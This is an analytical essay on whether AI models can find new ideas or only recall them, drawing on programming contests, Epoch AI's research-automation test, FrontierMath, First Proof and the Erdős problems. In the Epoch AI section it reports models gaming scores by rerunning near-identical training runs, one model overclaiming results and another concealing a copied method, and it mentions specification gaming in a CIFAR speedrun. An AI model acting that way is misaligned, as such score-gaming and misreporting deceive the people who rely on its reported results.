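| Label | What the solver needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Prepared code or a known deep result | Find the fewest digits to change in a long string of 0s and 1s so that it contains a given shorter string |
| Logic | A careful derivation, step by step | Count the ways to divide numbers into groups so that the gaps between each group's largest and smallest members add up to at most t |
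| Observation | One insight, after which the program is short | Decide who wins a game in which two players take turns painting over red and blue cells |

The models did well on topics that depend on knowledge and logic, but the majority were rated below 1500 on most topics that depend on observation, such as game theory. A contestant rated 1500 has about a 5% chance of solving a problem rated 2000 under the usual rating formula. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, had an overall rating of 2116 and solved 83% of the easy problems and 53% of the medium ones. No model in the test solved any of the hard problems, which are rated above 3000 and which more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve.

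*LiveCodeBench Pro* also compares reasoning models with plain versions of the same models, which is close to the comparison needed for the invented example of the two models. In combinatorics, DeepSeek-R1 was rated nearly 1,400 points above the plain DeepSeek V3. In game theory, its advantage was among the smallest, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with reasoning switched on. So in early 2025, reasoning at length seems to have helped models carry out a derivation much more than it helped them find the idea behind one.

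But repeated attempts helped with observation problems. With ten attempts per problem, o4-mini's rating at medium effort rose from 1793 to 2334. Three of the five topics that gained most were game theory, case work and greedy algorithms (which take the best-looking option at each step). On these, a solver can often guess the conclusion and let the judge test it. So the models could sometimes produce the right insight but not reliably identify it, which is weak search. On the hard problems, ten attempts still produced no solutions, so those results don't distinguish very weak search from none.

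The painting game shows a problem with the labels. If one colour has more cells, its player wins. If the numbers are equal, the result depends on the lengths of the stretches where the colours alternate. The medallists' solution is to write a program that works out the results for short stretches, then notice that they repeat every 34 cells. The models in the main test couldn't run programs, so they had no easy way to do this experiment. A solver could also skip the experiment by recognising the game as Dawson's Kayles, whose cycle of 34 mathematicians have long known. A model could therefore fail this "observation" problem because it lacked tools or knowledge.

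The scores are also old. Later in 2025, an OpenAI system solved every problem at the ICPC World Finals, and in 2026 another OpenAI system solved contest problems that no human finalist solved.

### Exact answers and open-ended scores

That second result comes from the World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. The finals have two divisions. In the algorithm division, the problem setters already have a fast method that gives exact answers, and a program either passes the tests or fails. In the heuristic division, entrants get one problem that nobody expects to solve perfectly, and programs earn points based on the quality of their answers.

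Planning a van's route through 1,000 stops is a typical heuristic problem. There are too many routes to check them all, so a program might start with any route, swap two stops, keep the change if the route gets shorter, and repeat this millions of times. Every finalist knows this technique, so they compete on which changes to try, how to score them quickly, and when to temporarily accept a worse route to escape one that no small change can shorten. Entrants are searching for a program that searches well, and they have no stored answer that shows when to stop improving it.

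In 2025 a human won the heuristic division. Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, scored about 1.81 trillion points against 1.65 trillion for OpenAI's model, a lead of about 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The model finished ahead of the other 11 human finalists. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* adds that it worked without help for ten hours under the same rules as the humans. This result shows at most that the model searched a little less well than the best person, which is hardly a sign that it is unable to search.

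Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers of the 2026 finals chose a heuristic problem meant to favour humans, and that OpenAI's system still won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. OpenAI's models had not been good enough for the algorithm division in 2025. In 2026 the system solved all five problems in that division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. OpenAI sponsored the event, as The Decoder notes, but the algorithm problems had objective tests.

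Those two algorithm problems were probably at least as hard as the ones every model failed in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, and AtCoder's algorithm problems have a reputation for depending on insight more than on prepared code. So the failures of early 2025 don't show a lasting limit on what language models can do. But the problem setters had solutions, and the problems may not have required a technique new to the field.

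The heuristic result fits the 2021 description of search very closely, since the whole task is to find an input that scores high. It is weaker evidence about what the model can do without outside help. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) let entrants resubmit every five minutes without penalty, and fresh inputs decided the final ranking. Entrants can also test each change on their own examples within seconds. A system that knows many tricks can improve a lot under those conditions, because it finds out almost immediately which ones work.

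### Inventing a training method

Experiments in machine learning give slower and noisier feedback. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a way of training language models. The models had to improve on a strong existing method, and Epoch AI compared their gains with those of a recent human invention that the models had not seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of processor time for its experiments but had no internet access.

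The human invention is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program that crashes might earn a reward of 0, and the model learns only that something in several hundred tokens was wrong. SDPO also uses the error message. The model rereads its attempt alongside the message and reassesses each token. Training then makes the tokens that now look worse less likely. People had already trained models on their own better-informed output, so matching SDPO may have required cleverly combining existing ideas more than inventing a wholly new one.

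Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of it. But the method made training much slower, and the figure falls to 15% when scores are compared after similar training times. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it had.

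Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If ten runs of a useless method differ only by chance, the best will beat the true mean by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations. The models' working shows they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). This behaviour counts against the explanation that the models lacked search, because they recognised that an action would raise their measured score and took it. However, they were pursuing the score instead of a better method.

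Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its report, and their results are harder to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score with a partial copy of SDPO. It didn't mention the method in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Owen and Bye think memory explains most of its score. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but gave up after several experiments went badly. The researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it too failed to match the published result.

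These later runs make the original failures less informative about search. If a model can't match SDPO even with the paper, then lacking the idea can't be the only reason it failed without the paper. Models also struggle to put ideas into practice. The difference between a model's scores with and without the paper would better measure how much the missing idea lowered its score. Lack of background knowledge is a less likely cause of the failures, since the models knew the field well enough to reuse earlier methods.

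The most likely explanation is that models search poorly when each test takes a lot of processor time. If a full training run took 50 hours of processor time, a model could do only 60 runs, whereas an AtCoder entrant can try thousands of changes. The model would have to judge in advance which experiments were worth running. In 2021, Yudkowsky singled out this kind of planning as a reason to expect that science needs consequentialist thinking, while mathematics might not.

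The comparison with a successful paper is also harsh, because many human ideas fail and most researchers given the same 3,000 hours would probably not match SDPO either. A fairer estimate would need many target papers and some human attempts under the same conditions. *ResearchGym* (2026) offers a suitable design. Its tasks cover several fields of machine learning and keep the data, evaluation code and older methods from papers published in 2025, but withhold each paper's main idea.

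Other tests from 2026 had similar results, with one partial exception. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models compete offline to speed up the training of a neural network. It found that the models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. The forum post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 got the best result at training a small image classifier as fast as possible, a task with quicker feedback, but that it also gamed the rules.

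*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents no score to improve, so they had to decide for themselves what would count as progress, which neither a programming contest nor Epoch AI's test requires. The agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' own authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help, including writing and running the experiments, but made little progress on the questions. A lack of technical knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they made so little progress, though two papers are too few to establish a general limit.

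## Research-level problems with known answers: FrontierMath and First Proof

Olympiad setters have to choose problems that students can solve in an afternoon, but mathematicians who write problems for AI models can draw on all of modern mathematics and keep the solutions off the internet. Two projects do this. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath consists of hard problems with answers that a program can check. First Proof, a non-profit run by university mathematicians, uses small results from unpublished research as problems and has experts read the models' proofs.

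### How FrontierMath works

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems for the benchmark, and Epoch AI has published only twelve of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and a Tier 4 problem can take weeks.

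According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can use up to a million tokens on a problem and run short Python programs. It then submits a few lines of code that return its answer, often a whole number. It gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise, regardless of its reasoning.

OpenAI funded the benchmark, and in October 2025 it had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. The results in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* show no sign that this gave its models an unfair advantage. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from the company and only three of the other 28.

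### Scores before and after the 2026 revision

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on Tier 4, solving six of the 48 problems. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 19% on Tier 4 and 38% on the lower tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4.

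The June scores come from a different version of the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350.

Models had lost points they deserved because of some of the errors. One public problem contained a mistake, and several models had been giving the right answer to the question as printed. With these errors, a perfect solver would have scored well below 100% on the original version. Epoch AI's *AI in math* records that by October 2025 models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and that Burnham judged less than 70% to be within their reach. Some of the problems that looked out of reach probably had faulty statements or answers.

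Epoch AI also re-scored some older models on the new version. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Only scores from the same version are directly comparable.

The corrections probably explain only part of the rise from 13% to 88%. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 41 private ones. Even if GPT-5 Pro had solved all 12 corrected problems on top of its original six, it would have scored 18 out of 41, or 44%, which is half of Fable 5's score. Epoch AI also raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, which may explain some of the rest. But most of the improvement since October 2025 is probably real.

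Fable 5's 88% is about 36 of the 41 problems, so Tier 4 has little room left to separate the strongest models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, which combines several benchmarks. Epoch AI also runs two benchmarks of problems that were unsolved when it chose them, FrontierMath: Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős.

### Reaching the right number without a proof

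One of the public FrontierMath problems is to count the nonzero solutions of

x³y + y³z + z³x = 0

when x, y and z come from the finite field with 5¹⁸ elements. A finite field is a finite number system in which it is possible to add, subtract, multiply and divide. Two solutions count as one if the first is a multiple of the second. There are trillions of solutions, so no program could find them by trying every combination.

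A short program can easily count the solutions in smaller fields. It finds 6 in the field with 5 elements, 26 in the field with 25, and 126 in the field with 125. Each count is one more than the size of the field, but the obvious guess that this always holds is wrong for the field with 5¹⁸ elements, where it would give 3,814,697,265,626.

A theorem that André Weil proved in the 1940s leads to the right answer. For a smooth curve of this kind, the number of solutions in the field with 5ᵏ elements is

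5ᵏ + 1 − (a₁ᵏ + a₂ᵏ + … + a₆ᵏ),

where the six complex numbers a₁ to a₆ are the same for every k. The three small counts are enough to determine them, and they turn out to be the six solutions of a⁶ = −125. Their powers cancel out for k from 1 to 5, which is why the simple pattern looked right. When k is 18, each power is (−125)³ = −1,953,125. The six of them add 11,718,750 to the count, and the answer is 3,814,708,984,376.

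A model can get this number without proving anything. It has to recall Weil's theorem, count three small cases and do some arithmetic. It doesn't have to check that the curve is smooth, although the theorem requires smoothness. The problem takes mostly knowledge and computation, with very little search. It is a graduate exercise, though, and Tier 4 problems presumably take many more steps.

The long answer rules out lucky guesses, and a solver who trusts the first pattern will get the problem wrong. But a score of one point doesn't show whether a model understood every step or relied on a plausible assumption that happened to be true. When Burnham evaluated Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in October 2025, he found that it used knowledge better and was more precise than earlier models, but had limited creativity. Someone has to read the solutions to make that kind of judgement.

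### First Proof's first two rounds

In *First Proof*, published in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions that had come up in their own research, asked for complete proofs, and gave anyone a week to try them with AI. The results were hard to interpret. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, reports that a partial proof of one problem turned up in an archived copy of its author's personal website. Harvard University adds that some submissions were nearly impossible to check, and that the organisers could not always tell how much people had helped the models.

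The organisers ran the second round themselves and set stricter rules. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. The contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with AI except in sessions where the provider kept no data. They then tried the problems on several strong models, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers eventually chose ten problems, none of which these models had solved, and dropped two other candidates because the answers followed quickly from published results.

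Four AI systems then had 24 hours to work on the ten problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which got a single prompt per problem. The others were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to split up the work and check drafts. About 30 referees read the 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, without knowing which system had written them. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

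Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing submission. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, had passing submissions for six problems and lost another to repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from UCLA had them for five each. Princeton's harness, which had technical faults during the run, had one for a single problem.

The contributors had written down in advance how hard each problem was for people. Their estimates are a poor guide to how the systems did:

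| Problem | Human effort, according to the contributors | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (topology) | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1 (computability theory) | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 (metric geometry) | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5 (random differential equations) | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 (lattice theory) | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |
| 2 (discrete geometry) | Possibly years, but quick for someone who knows a related paper | 3 of 4 |

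### What the referees found

Problem 2 is the clearest case of reliance on earlier work. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had recently published a proof about how short a paper Möbius band can be, after working on the question on and off for about four years. He changed the setting so that a system could not apply his result directly. The three successful systems translated his proof into the new setting, and some kept his labels and terminology. None properly credited him.

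The translation of Schwartz's proof falls between recall and problem-solving. The systems had to recognise that his paper was relevant and adapt each step, but they didn't have to find the central idea. This puts the translation in the middle of the range that Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*, which runs from reproducing a known solution to recombining known results in ways that can count as real research.

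Problem 6 is better evidence of search. Its two contributors had worked on it for months and considered their argument rather novel. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found a correct proof for about $11. One referee noted that the model's proof followed the same general strategy as the human proof, but without the concepts that explain why the strategy works. The human proof wasn't public, so the model can't have copied the strategy from it.

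ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5 impressed the referees, who called it novel. It used the stochastic sewing lemma, a published tool, differently from how the contributors did and established a stronger intermediate result. The proof seems to combine known techniques in an original way, so it may not be a new idea in the strictest sense.

Problem 3 shows a system reasoning well but missing a connection. In this problem, some weights add up to 1, and each is included independently with probability p. The question is for which values of p the included weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. If p is 0.4, three equal weights are a counterexample. At least two must be included to reach 0.4, and the chance of that is only 35.2%. The same weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2, and two equal weights rule out every p between 1/2 and 1.

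The hard part is values of p below 1/3. The contributors had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to a 1980s conjecture about sums of numbers, and they considered that connection the main novelty of their work. ProofCouncil found the counterexamples and proved the inequality for p of the form 1/k. It also proved the inequality for p of the form 2/k when k is at least 6, which appears to be a new result. Its main tool was a special case of that conjecture in slightly different notation, but it did not identify it as such. A system that worked mainly by matching problems to stored results should have been good at finding this connection.

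Other failures fit the shallow account better. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempted proof of Problem 4 cited a theorem that was essentially the problem itself, from a paper that contains no such theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues report that submissions often covered the routine parts in great detail and passed over the hardest step, sometimes with the assertion that the key claim followed from "standard arguments". A model that has learned what proofs look like but can't reliably tell whether its own proof works would fail in roughly this way.

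The systems could also make up for a lack of insight with persistence, as AlphaProof did at the 2024 olympiad. In *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), Abouzaid said that one system completed a strategy the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

### The third round

First Proof (2026) published the results of another round on 14 October, with ten new problems and proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored each submission from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank answer, so a wrong proof could lose points. A submission counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5.

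| System | Main model | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed, but the improvement in four months is still large. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36 in total and used one call per problem, so most of any search must have taken place in the model's own working. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and solved two more problems.

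ProofCouncil, MerLean and GPT-6 Astra could all search the web. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes another harness, which used GPT-6 Astra without web access on the same ten problems. It solved nine, after its operators lifted the time limit on two of them. GPT-6 Astra was public before the solutions came out, so it can't have learned them in training. But a language model graded the harness's work by comparing its conclusions with the published ones, and no expert refereed the proofs, so the nine solutions are weaker evidence than ProofCouncil's.

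The same researchers also tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol judges its own work on the second-round problems. Each session reviewed the intermediate results it had just produced, and together the sessions rejected only 3 of 831. A fresh session with the same model then reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The sample wasn't random, so the true error rate may differ. But the model evidently caught mistakes in a fresh session that it had missed in the original one, which helps explain why harnesses with separate checkers can do better than a single query.

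### Do these tests escape the objections to contests?

First Proof guards against contamination better than the olympiads do. Its contributors and organisers used AI as well as their own memory to look for existing solutions, and each round uses new problems. FrontierMath keeps its problems private but tests every new model on the same ones. Neither project can rule out a closely related result in the literature. Schwartz's problem had one by design, and everyone missed the archived proof in the first round.

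These results only partly answer the objection about known techniques. The second-round systems did best when a problem resembled published results, and even ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5 relied on an existing tool. But picking the right few techniques is much harder here than at the olympiad, because the research literature contains far more techniques than an olympiad syllabus and, without practice books, there are few worked examples of the same type. So recombining known techniques at this level is better evidence of search than doing so at the olympiad.

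The organisers' choice of second-round problems provides the most useful comparison for the 2021 claim. They kept only problems that the standard version of GPT-5.5 had failed in April 2026 with a 30-minute limit. About a month later, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five of the ten. The two models presumably share most of their knowledge, and the Pro version mainly does more computation per question. This resembles the invented example in which one model reasons at length and the other doesn't. The selection biases the comparison, because the standard version might have solved some of the problems on a second try, but bad luck is unlikely to explain its failure on all five that Pro solved.

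Yudkowsky's possible exception for mathematics fits First Proof poorly, because the systems had no proof checker to identify correct drafts. The exception fits FrontierMath better, since a model can test its guesses with Python and only has to submit an answer.

Both tests also leave out part of what mathematicians do. Abouzaid and colleagues write that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving things, and that they have no concrete proposal for measuring it. Their problems also come with a guarantee that a proof of a few pages exists. A mathematician starting on an open problem doesn't know how long a proof will be, or whether existing techniques are enough to find one.

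## When a "solved" open problem was already in the literature

Some problems listed as open were already solved in an old paper that nobody has connected to them. The best-documented cases involve Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions across his papers and letters. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved.

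### Ten problems in October 2025

One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University came across problem 339 on Bloom's site and thought it looked too easy to be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he asked ChatGPT, which told him there was a reference. On 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had "solved" the problem (the quotation marks are his) by realising that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier.

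Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems, bringing the total to ten, and partial solutions to another 11. Sellke announced the ten as problems "listed as open", but Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all had been open for decades.

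Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as quoted in eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025). (The Decoder quotes the word as "misinterpretation".) He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he had not seen a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted the mistake.

Much of the confusion came from the word "found", which can mean either locating an existing solution or working one out. Bubeck's first post made clear which he meant, but Weil's did not. Some critics then wrongly blamed the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But for problem 339, ChatGPT had pointed Sawhney to the earlier work, and it was people who presented the references as a discovery.

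Finding the papers was still useful. An old paper may use different terms and never mention Erdős, so a program has to recognise that two differently worded statements are equivalent. But finding the papers is almost no evidence about whether GPT-5 could have solved any of the ten problems itself.

### Google DeepMind's test of 700 problems

In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind took a week to run Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on every problem that Bloom's site still marked as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia's built-in checker, which reads proofs in ordinary language, discarded most of the answers. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant field, quickly cut the remaining 212 candidates to 27. Specialists then studied those and consulted outside experts when they couldn't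 tell whether a correct answer was new.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own checker | 212 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but only for a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem, with a solution already in print | 8 |
| Correct for the intended problem and seemingly new | 5 |

Aletheia itself pointed to the literature for five of the eight problems with published solutions. For the other three, it produced proofs that seemed to be its own, and people later found earlier ones.

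The five seemingly new answers are modest. Three each settle only one part of a multi-part problem. Another, for problem 652, follows immediately from a published theorem. The experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself and some were at the level of graduate exercises. The best is probably the proof for problem 1051, which shows that a certain kind of infinite sum is always irrational. Aletheia and a group of mathematicians later extended that result into a paper.

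Checking the literature took longer than any other part of the project. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as people found earlier work or problems with the wording. Quanta Magazine gives the totals as four new and nine old, so another one may have changed category since. The team calls its count an upper bound and finds it highly plausible that people had discovered the remaining solutions too, but never published them because they seemed unimportant.

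If a system can solve only easy problems, most of its answers will already be in print, because easy problems are the ones that someone else is likely to have solved in passing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 of the 700 problems are easy, and that 30 of these have an unnoticed solution in print, as do 30 of the 650 harder ones. Then about 9% of all the problems have a published solution, but a system that solves only the easy ones will find that 60% of its solutions were already published. A high rate of duplication therefore doesn't show that the system was remembering, since it would happen even if the system derived every proof from scratch.

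### Two solutions that turned out to be old

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof for Erdős problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman that had already settled the problem.

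The problem starts with a set A of whole numbers whose share of the numbers up to N shrinks towards zero as N grows. It asks whether there is always a set B, with far fewer than √N members up to N, such that every number in A is the sum of two numbers in B. For comparison, about 2√N numbers are enough to produce every number up to N in this way. For example, the digits 0 to 9 and the tens from 10 to 90 produce every number below 100.

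The 1977 theorem says that for almost every choice of n numbers up to N, B needs at least as many members as the smaller of

n / log N and √N / 2.

If N is 10²⁰ and n is a trillion, A contains only one number in 100 million, but B still needs about five billion members, half of √N. Joining such sets from larger and larger ranges gives one thin set A for which B can't be much smaller than √N, so the answer is no.

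Aletheia had already linked the problem to this paper. Aletheia's answer went through the 1977 argument without naming Erdős and Newman, then gave the reference in the last line. Without that line, a reader could easily have taken the proof for Aletheia's own.

Problem 397 is about central binomial coefficients. Write C(m) for the number of ways to choose m things from 2m, so that C(2) = 6, C(3) = 20 and C(4) = 70. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether two products of different numbers of this kind can be equal in only finitely many ways. Aletheia found an infinite family of equal products, which begins with

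C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49).

You can check this without calculating the enormous numbers C(50) and C(49). The first two factors multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the left and 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the right, which is 3.96 times as much. C(x) divided by C(x − 1) is always 4 − 2/x, which is also 3.96 when x = 50, so including C(50) on the left and C(49) on the right makes the two sides equal. The other members of the family work the same way.

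Other people later got the same counterexample from GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof-checking tool from the company Harmonic. Then someone noticed that the problem was nearly identical to one from the 2012 selection test for China's IMO team. People had discussed the test problem on a web forum, where one poster called it "too easy", and that discussion could well have been in the models' training data.

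We can't tell where an answer came from just because two systems both produced it. Both may have learned it from the same source, but a capable solver who knows the rule for C(x) / C(x − 1) might also find it within an hour.

### When the wording makes a problem easy

Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 were to questions Erdős did not mean to ask. Some problems were missing a condition because of a copying error, and Aletheia also misread technical terms because nobody had told it which definitions the website uses.

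A missing condition makes a large difference in problem 654. The question is whether, given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on the horizontal axis, at powers of 2 to the left and right of the centre, and half on the vertical axis, at powers of 3 above and below it. From any point on one axis, the points on the other come in mirror pairs at equal distances, so no point has more than three-quarters of n different distances. No four of the points lie on a circle, because that would require a power of 2 to equal a power of 3, which is impossible here.

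The answer to the listed question is therefore no. But Erdős had elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which rules out a construction with half the points on each axis. Aletheia also tried the version with this condition and got it wrong. Feng and colleagues count the result as a partial solution and as one of their five new results.

Erdős himself made the mistake in problem 75. The problem is to find an infinite graph (a network of points and links) that needs uncountably many colours if linked points must differ in colour, although every finite part of it contains a large group of unlinked points. Erdős stated it correctly in two papers, but in a third he left out a limit on the size of the graph. Bloom's site accurately copied the faulty version, which Aletheia solved by applying a theorem from 2020. Lean can't catch this kind of mistake because it checks only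 whether a proof establishes the statement someone typed in. A person still has to decide whether that is the statement Erdős meant.

### Verdicts that change

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. According to Scientific American, by February 2026 the record showed that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since the previous October, mostly by searching the literature. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof for an unsolved problem with little human input.

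One of the strongest early cases was problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, which Barreto and Price solved in January 2026 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Tao called it a milestone and wrote that AI had solved it more or less autonomously, after feedback on a first attempt, and that as far as anyone knew the result had not been published. But people had found similar results with similar proofs. Tao also noted that for most of the earlier problems credited to AI, someone had later found a published solution. Barreto stresses that the proof for 728 closely follows earlier human arguments, apparently by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

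| Problem | Early verdict | What people found |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | First solution by a language model alone | A theorem that Erdős and Newman published in 1977 |
| 397 | New counterexample | A Chinese selection test from 2012 |
| 659 | Solved by Aletheia | Nearly the same construction in a 2014 blog post |
| 1089 | Solved by Aletheia | A remark in a 1981 paper |
| 728 | Solved by GPT-5.2 Pro | Similar results and methods, but not the result itself |

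Feng and colleagues also name problems 281 and 1026 among those whose solutions people first announced as new and then found in the literature. Yet their table of new results by AI includes 281, which shows how hard it is to keep such a list consistent.

A single earlier paper can overturn the verdict that a solution is new, and no amount of searching can rule one out. In practice, "new" means that nobody has yet found an earlier source, much as "open" on Bloom's site means that nobody has yet found a solution.

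### Three ways to produce the same proof

A model can look up a proof, reproduce it from memory or derive it. All three may produce the same text, but only deriving it requires the model to work out the proof by search. Feng and colleagues worry most about reproduction from memory, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". A model may repeat an argument from its training without any sign of this, and readers then credit it with someone else's idea.

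They suspect that this happened with problem 1089. Erdős asked how many points in d-dimensional space guarantee at least n different distances between them. In three dimensions, six points are not enough to guarantee three distances, because the corners of a regular octahedron have only two. Aletheia used a generalisation of the octahedron to show that the number can't be too small, and a theorem from a 1983 paper to show that it can't be too large. For large d, the two limits together give an answer of about

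dⁿ⁻¹ / (n − 1)!

The same answer appears in a remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia never opened this paper, according to its log, but it often mentioned the 1983 sequel. Feng and colleagues think plagiarism from memory is very likely. The case seems less clear, because the construction is standard and the model openly cited the theorem that covers the harder half of the argument. A system with the sequel in memory would have had little left to derive.

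Logs of this kind can show whether a model looked something up, but not what it remembered. Mistakes are sometimes better evidence of that. For problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem by its number and year, but the team could find no such theorem. A 1998 paper contains a similar result with different exponents, so the model was probably misremembering it. Its overall argument still worked once people corrected the numbers.

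If a proof contains a step that the earlier source lacks, that is evidence that the model did more than recall that source. Problem 659 asks for a set of points with few different distances overall but at least three among any four points. The 2014 blog post uses essentially the same grid as Aletheia but doesn't rule out one arrangement of four points, a trapezoid, which Aletheia's proof does. All squared distances in Aletheia's grid are whole numbers, while the trapezoid needs two squared distances with the irrational ratio (3 − √5)/2. So even if the model remembered the grid from the post, it must have got this step elsewhere or worked it out.

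Sometimes none of this evidence is enough. Another of Google DeepMind's models proved a stronger version of problem 75 by essentially the same argument as a 1982 paper by Erdős and two colleagues, which the model didn't cite. The team studied the logs and still couldn't tell whether the model had rediscovered the proof or remembered it.

Experiments could reveal more than logs. Researchers could change the problem so that the published proof no longer works, as they have done with contest problems. Aletheia's failure on the harder version of problem 654 is a small example of what this can reveal. They could also train two otherwise identical models, one with the old paper and everything derived from it, and one without. If only the first can produce the proof, it was probably relying on memory. This comparison is expensive, and outsiders can do it only with models whose training data is public.

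Asking a model to solve the problem again is less informative. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to present the problem as if it were easier. A model that fails under one prompt may therefore still have memorized the proof.

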